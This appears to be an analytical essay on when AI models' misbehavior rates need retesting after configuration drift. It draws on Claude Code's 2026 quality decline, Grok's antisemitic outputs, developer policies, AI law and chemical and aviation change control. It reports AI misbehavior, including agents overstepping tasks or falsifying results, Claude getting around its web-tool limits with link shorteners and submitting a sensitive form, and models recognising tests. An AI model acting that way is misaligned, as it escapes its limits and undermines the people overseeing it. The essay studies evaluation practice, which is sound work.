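# When to Retest an AI Model's Misbehavior Rates After Its Configuration Changes

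## What a misbehavior rate measures and how a configuration drifts

Developers test large language models before release for misbehavior, such as falsifying a record or deleting files that the user meant to keep. Testers run the model through a set of situations many times. The misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which the model does something its developer or user would not approve of. Developers rely partly on these rates to justify releasing a model.

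A model's configuration is everything besides its weights that shapes its behavior, including its instructions, its tools and how much room it has to reason. The weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and hold what the model has learned. The tested configuration is the exact setup in which a tester measured a rate. After release, the weights stay the same, but the configuration changes as product teams add tools, customers put the model into other software, and users adjust settings. Configuration drift is the growing difference between the tested configuration and the ones in use. The practical problem is to decide how much drift should require measuring the rates again.

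### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs the company's Claude models in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. From early March 2026, users complained that it had become worse. The fullest account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23), traces the complaints to three separate changes.

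On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model puts into a request, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen looked frozen, and in the company's tests, medium effort did only slightly worse on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. The company reversed the change on April 7.

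On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to improve efficiency. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted that reasoning again on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

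The last change came on April 16, alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line on April 20.

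InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that none of the three changes touched the weights. A new model arrived on April 16, which complicates this a little, but the brevity line also lowered the score of the older Opus 4.6, whose weights were the same as in February.

Anthropic's tests and its employees' own use of the program did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague and uneven decline. Many employees were running a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also masked the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. The company considered this a corner case, but the software developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, had eleven such sessions open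 and guessed that he spent more time in stale sessions than in fresh ones.

The episode concerned coding quality, not misbehavior. Neither Anthropic nor its critics reported a misbehavior rate, and there is no evidence in the record that Claude became more likely to deceive anyone. But the agent's habits seem to have changed. InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude moved from researching first toward editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

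### One rate, three conditions

A misbehavior rate depends on three things, which a formula makes explicit:

r(M, C, S) = P(misbehavior | model M, configuration C, situation drawn from S)

M stands for the model's weights, C for its configuration and S for the mix of situations it faces. If the model misbehaves in k of n test runs, k/n estimates its misbehavior rate for one choice of M, C and S. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a formula of the same form. It models the probability that a given model takes an unsanctioned action in a given test environment, conditional on twelve factors that the researchers could vary independently. Some of these factors belong to the configuration, such as an instruction to act independently, and others belong to the situation, such as a threat to replace the model.

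A measured rate can depend heavily on the choice of S. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their environments, so they reworked the scenarios until some appeared. Because the scenarios were built to elicit the behavior, the study focuses more on changes in the rate than on its absolute level, though this is only one reason for that focus. Changing C can also change S. A model without access to email never faces a situation in which it could suppress a message, so adding a tool changes what can go wrong as well as how often it does.

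Changing a model's configuration can change its misbehavior rate substantially, even when the weights stay fixed. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, offering the agent only task-relevant tools cut the average misbehavior rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 52% in one agent framework and 32% in another. Task performance is similarly sensitive to configuration. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks, the information given to the agent affected its score more than the choice of model did.

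A released model has no single configuration, so its rate in use is an average over all the configurations people run it in, each counted by its share of use:

R = w₁ · r(M, C₁, S₁) + w₂ · r(M, C₂, S₂) + …

R can drift even if no new configuration appears. Lowering a default, as Anthropic did on March 4, mostly moves users from one existing configuration to another. The average can also hide a large local change. If an update doubles the rate from 1% to 2% in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

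### The parts of a configuration and who can change them

Four parties can alter a configuration: the developer, who trains the model; a product team, often at the same company, that builds an application around it; an operator, a business that deploys the model to its own customers or administers its employees' access; and the user, who makes the requests. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that with each message, the program combines the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's project instructions, the conversation so far and any open files into a single request. The weights that process the request are read-only.

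- The system prompt comes from the product team, or from the operator in an application of its own. Users can add standing instructions, in Claude Code through a file named CLAUDE.md. Rewrites can be drastic: in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.
- Tools and permissions determine what the model can do beyond writing text. Product teams supply tools, users connect their own accounts, and administrators allow or block both. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect iCloud mail and calendars, which the model can then search and, in the calendar's case, edit.
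- The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The developer sets the maximum, the product team decides what to keep and what to drop (the March 26 bug was an error in exactly this), and users fill the window by working in long sessions.
- The reasoning budget, which products often call effort, has a default that the product team picks. Users can usually override it. When users complained about Claude Code in the spring, Anthropic referred Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) to a post explaining that anyone could change the setting. The budget governs more than thinking time. According to Hallie, it also affects how many files Claude reads and how much it checks before returning to the user. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising the effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from medium to extra high, with weights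 and framework fixed, raised the number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4.
- Sampling settings control how the software picks each next word fragment from the probabilities that the model computes. Whoever sends the request sets them, as far as the developer permits, and users of chat products seldom see them.
- Memory carries information from one session to the next. The product team builds it and the user fills it, often without deciding to.
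- The agent framework is the software that wraps the model, gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Claude Code is one, and operators can write their own or take a third party's. A framework may even alter M. Users told InfoQ's readers, by way of the discussion site Reddit, that Claude Code hands some subtasks to a smaller model, Haiku, and that only detailed logs reveal it.

The party that measured the rate, usually the developer, thus controls only some of what the rate depends on.

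### Announced, unannounced and accidental drift

Companies announce some drift. Anthropic explained the lower effort default in a dialog inside the program, and OpenAI keeps a running log of changes in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, the entries included automations that start when something changes in a connected app and, for the model GPT-6 Pro, several agents working in parallel on parts of one task. Claude Code went from version 2.1.116 on April 20 to 2.1.267 on September 9. *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) counts 53 updates in the September release alone, including a new setting that caps the effort level.

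Unannounced drift is a deliberate change that users are not told about. Anthropic's account mentions a notice for the effort change but none for the brevity line. One commenter quoted by InfoQ found it deceptive to publish benchmark results under one system prompt and then replace the prompt without telling anyone. The boundary between announced and unannounced drift is blurry. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reports that executives at first answered complaints by pointing to entries in the public changelog, which did little for customers who felt misled.

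Accidental drift is a change that nobody intended, like the bug of March 26. It can also arise below the product, in the software that serves the model. Willison (2025) records a faulty upgrade that degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. In a more serious case, accidental drift led to misbehavior by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Late on July 7, 2025, an update to code that Grok depended on brought back obsolete instructions, one of which directed it to reply to posts "just like a human". The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder reported that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model.

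Only people who know about a change can apply a rule such as "retest whenever someone adds a tool." The rule works for announced drift. For unannounced drift, only the party that made the change can apply it, and for accidental drift nobody can, because nobody knows anything changed.

### Material changes and the size of a change

A material change is one large enough that testers can no longer rely on the earlier results. A retest trigger is a rule stating which event requires someone to measure the rates again. Whether a change is material depends on how far the rate moved, which nobody knows before the retest, so a trigger has to be based on something visible beforehand, such as new weights or a new tool. As a result, a trigger will sometimes force a retest that finds no material change and sometimes miss a change that is material.

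Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing changes in misbehavior rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the rate by five. Järviniemi and colleagues use odds ratios instead. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. Going from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, and going from 33% to 50% takes them from roughly 1:2 to 1:1. Both odds ratios are about 2, so the two changes are about equal on this scale. For rare behaviors, the odds ratio is roughly the factor by which the rate itself grows.

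In the formula that Järviniemi and colleagues fit to their data, each factor multiplies the odds by its own amount:

odds of unsanctioned action = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here b is a baseline for the model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of factor i at its current setting. If configurations behaved this way, a developer could measure each change once and multiply the results. Anthropic's experience is a reason not to count on this, since the brevity line caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes".

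The kind of misbehavior a tester counts also matters. Järviniemi and colleagues study unprompted misbehavior, which nobody asked for, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message or a security analyst model dismissing an incident. Harmful compliance means carrying out a harmful request, whether a user made it or an attacker planted it in something the model reads. A single configuration change can affect the two differently. Access to a mailbox gives outsiders a place to plant instructions, while a larger reasoning budget gives the model more steps in which to overreach unasked. A real incident can involve both kinds. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", yet some of its Nazi references came with no prompting.

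### Five views on when to retest

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what should trigger a retest. The narrowest view is that only new weights require one, and the widest is that every configuration change does. Others would check each change against the safety argument, which is the stated reasons and evidence for judging a model's risk acceptable, and retest if the change undermines part of it. Some would approve kinds of change in advance and skip retesting for changes within agreed limits, while others would decide by monitoring the model in use. Supporters of each view can draw on change-control rules from nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, medicine and banking.

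The choice among retesting rules depends largely on three questions of fact: how far misbehavior rates move when only the configuration changes, whether the kind of change predicts that movement, and whether a retest can detect it. If rates hardly move, testing new weights is enough. Approving new tools as a class makes sense only if they affect the rate in similar ways, which isn't the case if one tool leaves it unchanged and another triples it. Detecting movement is difficult because repeated runs of the same setup differ a great deal and rare behaviors take very large samples to measure. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* attributes about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts to run-to-run noise. If a retest of practical size cannot distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate, requiring one after every change will produce many reassuring results that provide little evidence that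 the rate has stayed the same.

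## The view that only a changed model needs retesting

On the narrowest view, testers need to measure misbehavior rates only when a developer releases new weights. A rewritten system prompt, a longer context window or a third-party agent framework does not require a retest. Most of the rules that developers and legislators have written so far come close to this view. It is more defensible than it sounds, even though Claude's working habits seem to have shifted in the spring of 2026 without a change in weights.

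### Why tie the retest to the weights

Anyone who holds the file containing a model's weights can compute a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one number does, so an auditor with that access can settle whether two products run the same model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, draws the line between model and system in nearly the same place. It counts the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them as the model, along with any small adapter trained and attached to frozen weights. The system prompt, the temperature setting and any database the model searches belong to the surrounding system. Sun, Parker and colleagues want definitions that non-specialists can apply, and non-specialists need to be able to apply a retest trigger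 too. If only a changed model needs retesting, nobody has to decide whether a prompt edit was big enough to count.

Configurations are too numerous to test one by one. If each of the seven parts of a configuration had only four possible settings, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 configurations, and testing one model in all of them at 1,000 runs each would take more than 16 million runs. Real settings vary far more, since a system prompt can be any text. Configurations also change often. Claude Code's version number advanced by 151 in the 142 days between April 20 and September 9, 2026, so a tester who started over with each version would rarely finish one round before the next began.

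A fixed test setup also keeps results comparable. If a developer tests last year's model with one set of tools and this year's with another, the difference between the two rates reflects both the new weights and the new tools. Holding C and S constant in r(M, C, S) isolates the effect of M, which a developer most wants to know when deciding whether to release a model.

The developer is also usually better equipped to do the testing. It has the weights, the test situations, the software for grading runs and the computing budget, while a business that writes a new system prompt for its customer-service assistant usually has none of these. European law already separates the two roles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent running on another company's general-purpose model involves two regulated things, the model and the agent, and that the two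 providers can be different companies with different duties. Supporters of the narrow view can say that the developer should answer for the model and leave the rest to whoever assembles the product.

Testing less often may even improve the tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally called for evaluations every three months. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their methods, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If a three-month cycle strained one of the best-funded laboratories in the field, retesting after every product update looks unworkable.

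### Anthropic's triggers before and after February 2026

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company carried out a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. This meant either a fourfold gain in "Effective Compute" or six months' worth of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective Compute expresses an improvement on tests as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do, and its methods include better prompting and agent scaffolding, according to a footnote. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the effect of these improvements more precisely.

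So the older policy only partly followed the narrow view. Six months of improvements in prompts and frameworks could require Anthropic to reassess an existing model even if its weights had never changed. But this requirement depended on general progress, so a single new tool could not trigger it. The reassessment also concerned dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and no trigger covered how often a model falsifies a record.

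Anthropic dropped both numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks, and includes evaluations of behavior as well as capability. Between reports, Anthropic must provide an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also provide one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do. Neither judgment has a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) notes that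 the company also publishes a system card, a longer document reporting a model's test results, with each model release.

The current policy covers changes outside the model's weights mainly when they affect safeguards. If a Risk Report describes a protective measure, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy departures. This promise would cover weakening a filter that blocks weapons questions. It would not cover lowering the default effort in Claude Code or connecting a new tool, unless Anthropic had listed the old arrangement as a safeguard. The three-to-six-month schedule gives the company regular chances to review such changes, but the policy does not require it to rerun a model's tests for each report.

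Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, view the rewrite fairly favorably but object that it relies largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also report that Anthropic abandoned the old scheme partly because crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The phrase "significantly more capable" creates a weaker incentive of the same kind, because the declaration requires only another public analysis.

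### Laws that look to training

Legislators have written similar rules, partly because they started from company policies. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the clearest numerical test for when a modified model counts as new. Under their indicative criterion, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, it uses one third of a fixed figure instead. That figure is 10²⁵ operations, set in the AI Act, for models presumed to carry systemic risk, and 10²³, an indicative figure from the guidelines,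 for other general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Writing a system prompt uses no training compute, so it cannot exceed the limit.

This criterion determines who is responsible for a model and doesn't directly address when to retest it. In practice it affects retesting too, because a company below the threshold takes on none of a model provider's duties to document and evaluate what it has made. The criterion is also much looser than "any new weights." *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, broke its safety training. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, and unprompted misbehavior may respond differently, but the result shows that a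 compute threshold can miss a very large change in behavior even when the weights have changed.

In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg propose a hybrid test to separate insubstantial from substantial modifications. It keeps a compute threshold and adds a check of whether the modification introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. The risk check loses some of the simplicity that made the weights attractive as a trigger, because somebody has to assess the risk before knowing whether the rules require an assessment.

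California's SB 53 leaves the matter more open. It requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report.

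A developer could include tools and prompts in that explanation, and the statute's wording gives some support for doing so. SB 53 defines an AI *model* as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to how the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, defines an AI *system*. Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory definitions back to the OECD's and find that they blur the boundary between model and system. Still, the compute threshold suggests a focus on training, and a company that picks its own criteria has little reason to choose ones that require extra reports. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, moved close to California's law in the process.

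### Releases that change only the reasoning budget

Extended-reasoning products test this view in practice, because a company may sell the same weights under a new name. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. It published no separate system card and referred readers to the o3 card for safety details, saying that the underlying model was the same. Two months later, it used the GPT-5 system card to describe GPT-5's "pro" setting, which applies parallel compute to the same reasoning model.

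Google, by contrast, published a separate model card in August 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google reported in the card that Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Google had also developed new reinforcement-learning techniques to make the model use its longer reasoning, so Deep Think probably involved new training as well as a bigger reasoning budget. People who think only a changed model needs retesting would also recommend a separate card in that case, so the card is weaker evidence that Google disagrees with them than it first appears.

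OpenAI's handling of o3-pro follows this view exactly, which is somewhat uncomfortable. If o3-pro had behaved just like o3, nobody would have had a reason to pay more for it. Better answers need not mean more misbehavior, but extra reasoning often comes with extra actions. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 24.2 to 43.4 tool actions at the highest effort setting. If each action had, for illustration, an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping, the share of runs with at least one such step would rise from about 2.4% to about 4.2%, even though the weights and the model's conduct at each step had not changed.

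### The objections

Opponents start from cases in which behavior changed but the weights did not, such as the drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's misbehavior when it had only task-relevant tools. Sun and colleagues describe a criminal case in China in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model because it found that components around the model had elicited the behavior. The ruling supports the claim that each party should answer for what it controls, but it also means that users could learn little about the product from a clean record for the model.

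Some misbehavior cannot occur until the configuration allows it. In October 2026, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action it had seen in evaluations and internal use. In one, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A test of the same weights without web access would have found zero cases of either behavior, and that count would have been accurate for that configuration.

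A rule that requires retesting only after training also gives companies a reason to make their changes some other way. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study ways to obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They expect some companies that deploy high-risk systems to steer a model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can argue that they have avoided a substantial modification, which would give them a provider's duties. The effect on behavior may be the same. As a precedent, they cite seed producers who faced EU rules on genetically modified crops and used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

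Yew and colleagues offer this as a prediction, and they acknowledge that the Act was too new for many real cases to have been documented. Deliberate avoidance may also matter less than they fear. Prompting is cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so most companies would choose it even if they weren't trying to avoid the law. The rule has the same gap whatever a company's motive. A regulator would struggle to tell evasion from ordinary engineering, and punishing intent would do little to close the gap.

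Leaving everything around the model to the company that assembles the product works only if somebody writes workable rules for that company. Nannini and colleagues found that as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on AI agents, autonomous tool use or changes in behavior at runtime. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. Until rules for the product side exist and someone enforces them, the last party to do any testing is often a developer who tests only new weights.

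### What strong elicitation can and cannot cover

The best answer to these objections is that developers already test for the worst case. Let c(M, C) be a model's score on a test of some dangerous capability in configuration C, and let T be the score at which the capability becomes unacceptable. Testers search for the configuration C\* that gets the most out of the model, and they add a margin m for techniques that people may invent later. They then check whether

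c(M, C\*) + m < T

If so, an ordinary product update should not require a retest, because no configuration in use is likely to outperform C\* by more than m. A retest is needed when the weights change or when enough time has passed for outside progress to use up the margin.

Anthropic's 2025 policy followed this logic closely. Testers had to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Anthropic also included headroom in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after testing, and its six-month clock makes sense as a rough guess at how long that headroom would last. The method depends on doing the elicitation well. Anthropic admitted that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, although it thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

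For capabilities this is a good argument, because the tester and the attacker want the same thing. Both are trying to get the highest score out of the model, and both know roughly how: better prompts, more tools, more attempts. Unprompted misbehavior has no attacker. Users who want their code fixed are not searching for the prompt that makes an agent falsify a test result, and neither they nor the testers know in advance which prompt that would be. To carry the argument over, a developer would have to show that

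r(M, C, S) ≤ r(M, C\*, S\*)

for every configuration and mix of situations in use, where C\* and S\* are the worst ones that the testers found. That assumes the testers know which direction is worse. More tools and longer reasoning generally raise capability, but it is far less obvious whether a given instruction makes an agent more careful or more reckless.

Strong elicitation can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic called for capability tests on models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. A model that never had that training has different weights from the one customers use. Testing it can help establish the limits of the released model's abilities, but does not show how often the released model will misbehave without being asked to.

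Even a well-chosen worst case may not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Building scenarios that provoke misbehavior, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, is a sensible way to study what drives it. But if a developer finds a 40% misbehavior rate in such a scenario, the rate in use is presumably lower, and the developer still has almost no idea whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. To argue that misbehavior is rare in practice, the developer has to measure it in ordinary configurations, and those are the ones that change over time.

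Whether it is reasonable to retest only when the weights change depends on how misbehavior is distributed across settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates "pervasive" misalignment, meaning bad tendencies that a model shows broadly, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances. Thorough testing in one configuration has a fair chance of catching the pervasive kind, and if that were the only kind, waiting for new weights would be reasonable. Anthropic judges the expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment to be low. But it acknowledges that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect", and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Testing only the original configuration is a poor way to discover either problem.

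## The view that every configuration change needs a retest

At the opposite extreme is the view that any configuration change calls for new measurements, even if the weights stay the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models in four setups and concluded that testing each configuration separately should be "a minimum standard". Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, want developers of scientific agents to repeat safety tests after any change to the base model, system instructions, available tools or orchestration logic (the code that decides the agent's next step). They argue that safety should be handled like capability, which developers already measure for the whole agent because nobody assumes that a model with new chemistry tools performs as it did without them.

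### Why interactions make exemptions risky

Two settings interact when the effect of changing one depends on the other. The formula that Järviniemi and colleagues use leaves interactions out. With a term for one pair of settings, it becomes

odds of misbehavior = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + d₁₂(F₁, F₂))

where d₁₂ is the extra effect of having both settings at once. If such terms are large, an odds ratio that a developer measures for a new tool holds only in the configuration tested.

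Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs. Neither adding a web browser nor lengthening the context window changes that rate by itself, but doing both multiplies the odds of misbehavior by ten, which raises the rate to about 9%. A developer who tested each change separately against the original setup would find no increase from either.

The same framework can even have opposite effects on different models. On a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users' opinions to please them), one of Gringras's frameworks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. The average of the two is a gain of one point, which would look harmless. Lee and colleagues also found that a framework's effect varied from model to model, and they do not yet know which part of a framework is responsible. Until that is known, nobody can write a reliable list of changes that are safe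 to make without a retest.

This argument has weaknesses. Gringras scored models' answers to test questions, and Lee and colleagues measured harmful compliance, so neither study shows how often an agent misbehaves unprompted. Both also studied very large changes, such as putting a bare model into a complete framework, so the interactions they found are weak evidence about whether rewording a sentence in a system prompt matters. Not knowing which changes are harmless is a reason to find out, as well as a reason to retest. Lee and colleagues call for experiments that vary the parts of a framework one at a time. If those showed that some parts hardly matter, the case for retesting after every change to them would weaken. The view is therefore easier to defend as a temporary rule, while it is unknown which changes matter, than as a permanent one.

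### Two industries that examine every change

US aviation rules classify every change to an approved aircraft design as minor or major. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the current online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the manufacturer proposes and classifies the change, and certain companies may approve their own minor changes before submitting any data. For a major change, the company must submit data and show that both the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements.

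Two further provisions deal with interactions directly. Approval for a major change to an engine covers only the configuration on which the company made the change, unless the company names other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them. The FAA also considers all relevant earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is "significant", a classification that can oblige the company to meet newer safety standards. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

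US chemical plants have a similar rule with a narrower exemption. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, introduced it in February 1992 in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* on eCFR, requires written procedures for managing every change to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures except a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the design specification. Before making a change, the company must address the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it. The company must also revalidate its analysis of the whole process at least every five years, which gives it a chance to notice the combined effect of many small changes.

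OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management* count revisions to computer programs as changes. They also cover temporary changes, which have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody sets a time limit. Operators can adjust pressures and temperatures within established limits without a review, but they need one to go outside them.

Both rules assume that engineers can tell which changes are trivial. Aircraft engineers often can, because they can calculate how a new bracket affects weight and strength. Nobody can calculate how a new sentence in a system prompt affects an agent's honesty, so "no appreciable effect" would be a guess until someone ran the tests. The idea of a replacement in kind is easier to apply to AI models, but it needs a specification that includes everything the model reads. A new calendar tool with the same permissions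 as the old one but a different written description would not qualify, because the model receives different text.

### Flixborough

On June 1, 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. The works made a raw material for nylon by passing hot, pressurized cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through six reactors in a row. The official inquiry report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), traced the explosion to a change staff had made two months earlier.

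In late March the staff found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. They decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. Those at the meeting were focused on restarting production and regarded the pipe as a routine plumbing job. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. It was attached at each end to flexible bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe would withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the sideways forces on the bellows or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement.

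The staff tested the pipe only for leaks, and only up to 9 kg/cm². The plant's safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm². The court judged that a test to the relevant British Standard, which would have gone above 11 kg/cm², would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives the calculated failure point as 10.3 to 10.4 bar, above the pressure of the leak test and below the valve setting. After the leak test, the pipe ran for almost two months without obvious trouble.

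The US chemical rule would have covered this change, because the pipe was plainly not a replacement in kind and the rule does not exempt temporary changes. Somebody would have had to document the pipe's technical basis before the plant restarted, whereas the actual plant had no design calculations for the pipe as built. It is less certain that a reviewer would have seen the danger. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the court found that none of the senior staff could recognize what was "in essence a simple engineering problem". The court went beyond review and recommended that a competent person inspect and test such a system after any significant modification, before anyone uses it again.

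An earlier change would have been harder to catch. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, Mundy (2024) recounts that the staff had responded to a small leak by spraying cooling water onto the outside of the reactor. Nitrates in the water caused the crack. The plant's managers did not know that nitrates could do this, so even if someone had thought of the spray as a change, a review would probably have approved it.

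The Flixborough disaster gives some support to the view that every configuration change needs a retest. A review finds only the dangers that reviewers already understand, and developers understand much less about why agents misbehave than engineers understood about pipes in 1974. But the Flixborough pipe had passed a leak test at 9 kg/cm², which was real evidence about the wrong conditions. Running an agent through a few easy tasks after each update would have the same problem.

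### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of a Boeing airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in some conditions. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then modified it for low-speed flight, where the nose tended to pitch up. MCAS activated on two flights that crashed shortly after takeoff, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019.

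Boeing had indicated early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing increased the function's power to push the nose down during test flights in 2016, without submitting documents to the FAA that detailed the change (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change. But several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that they first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash (The Columbian, *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*).

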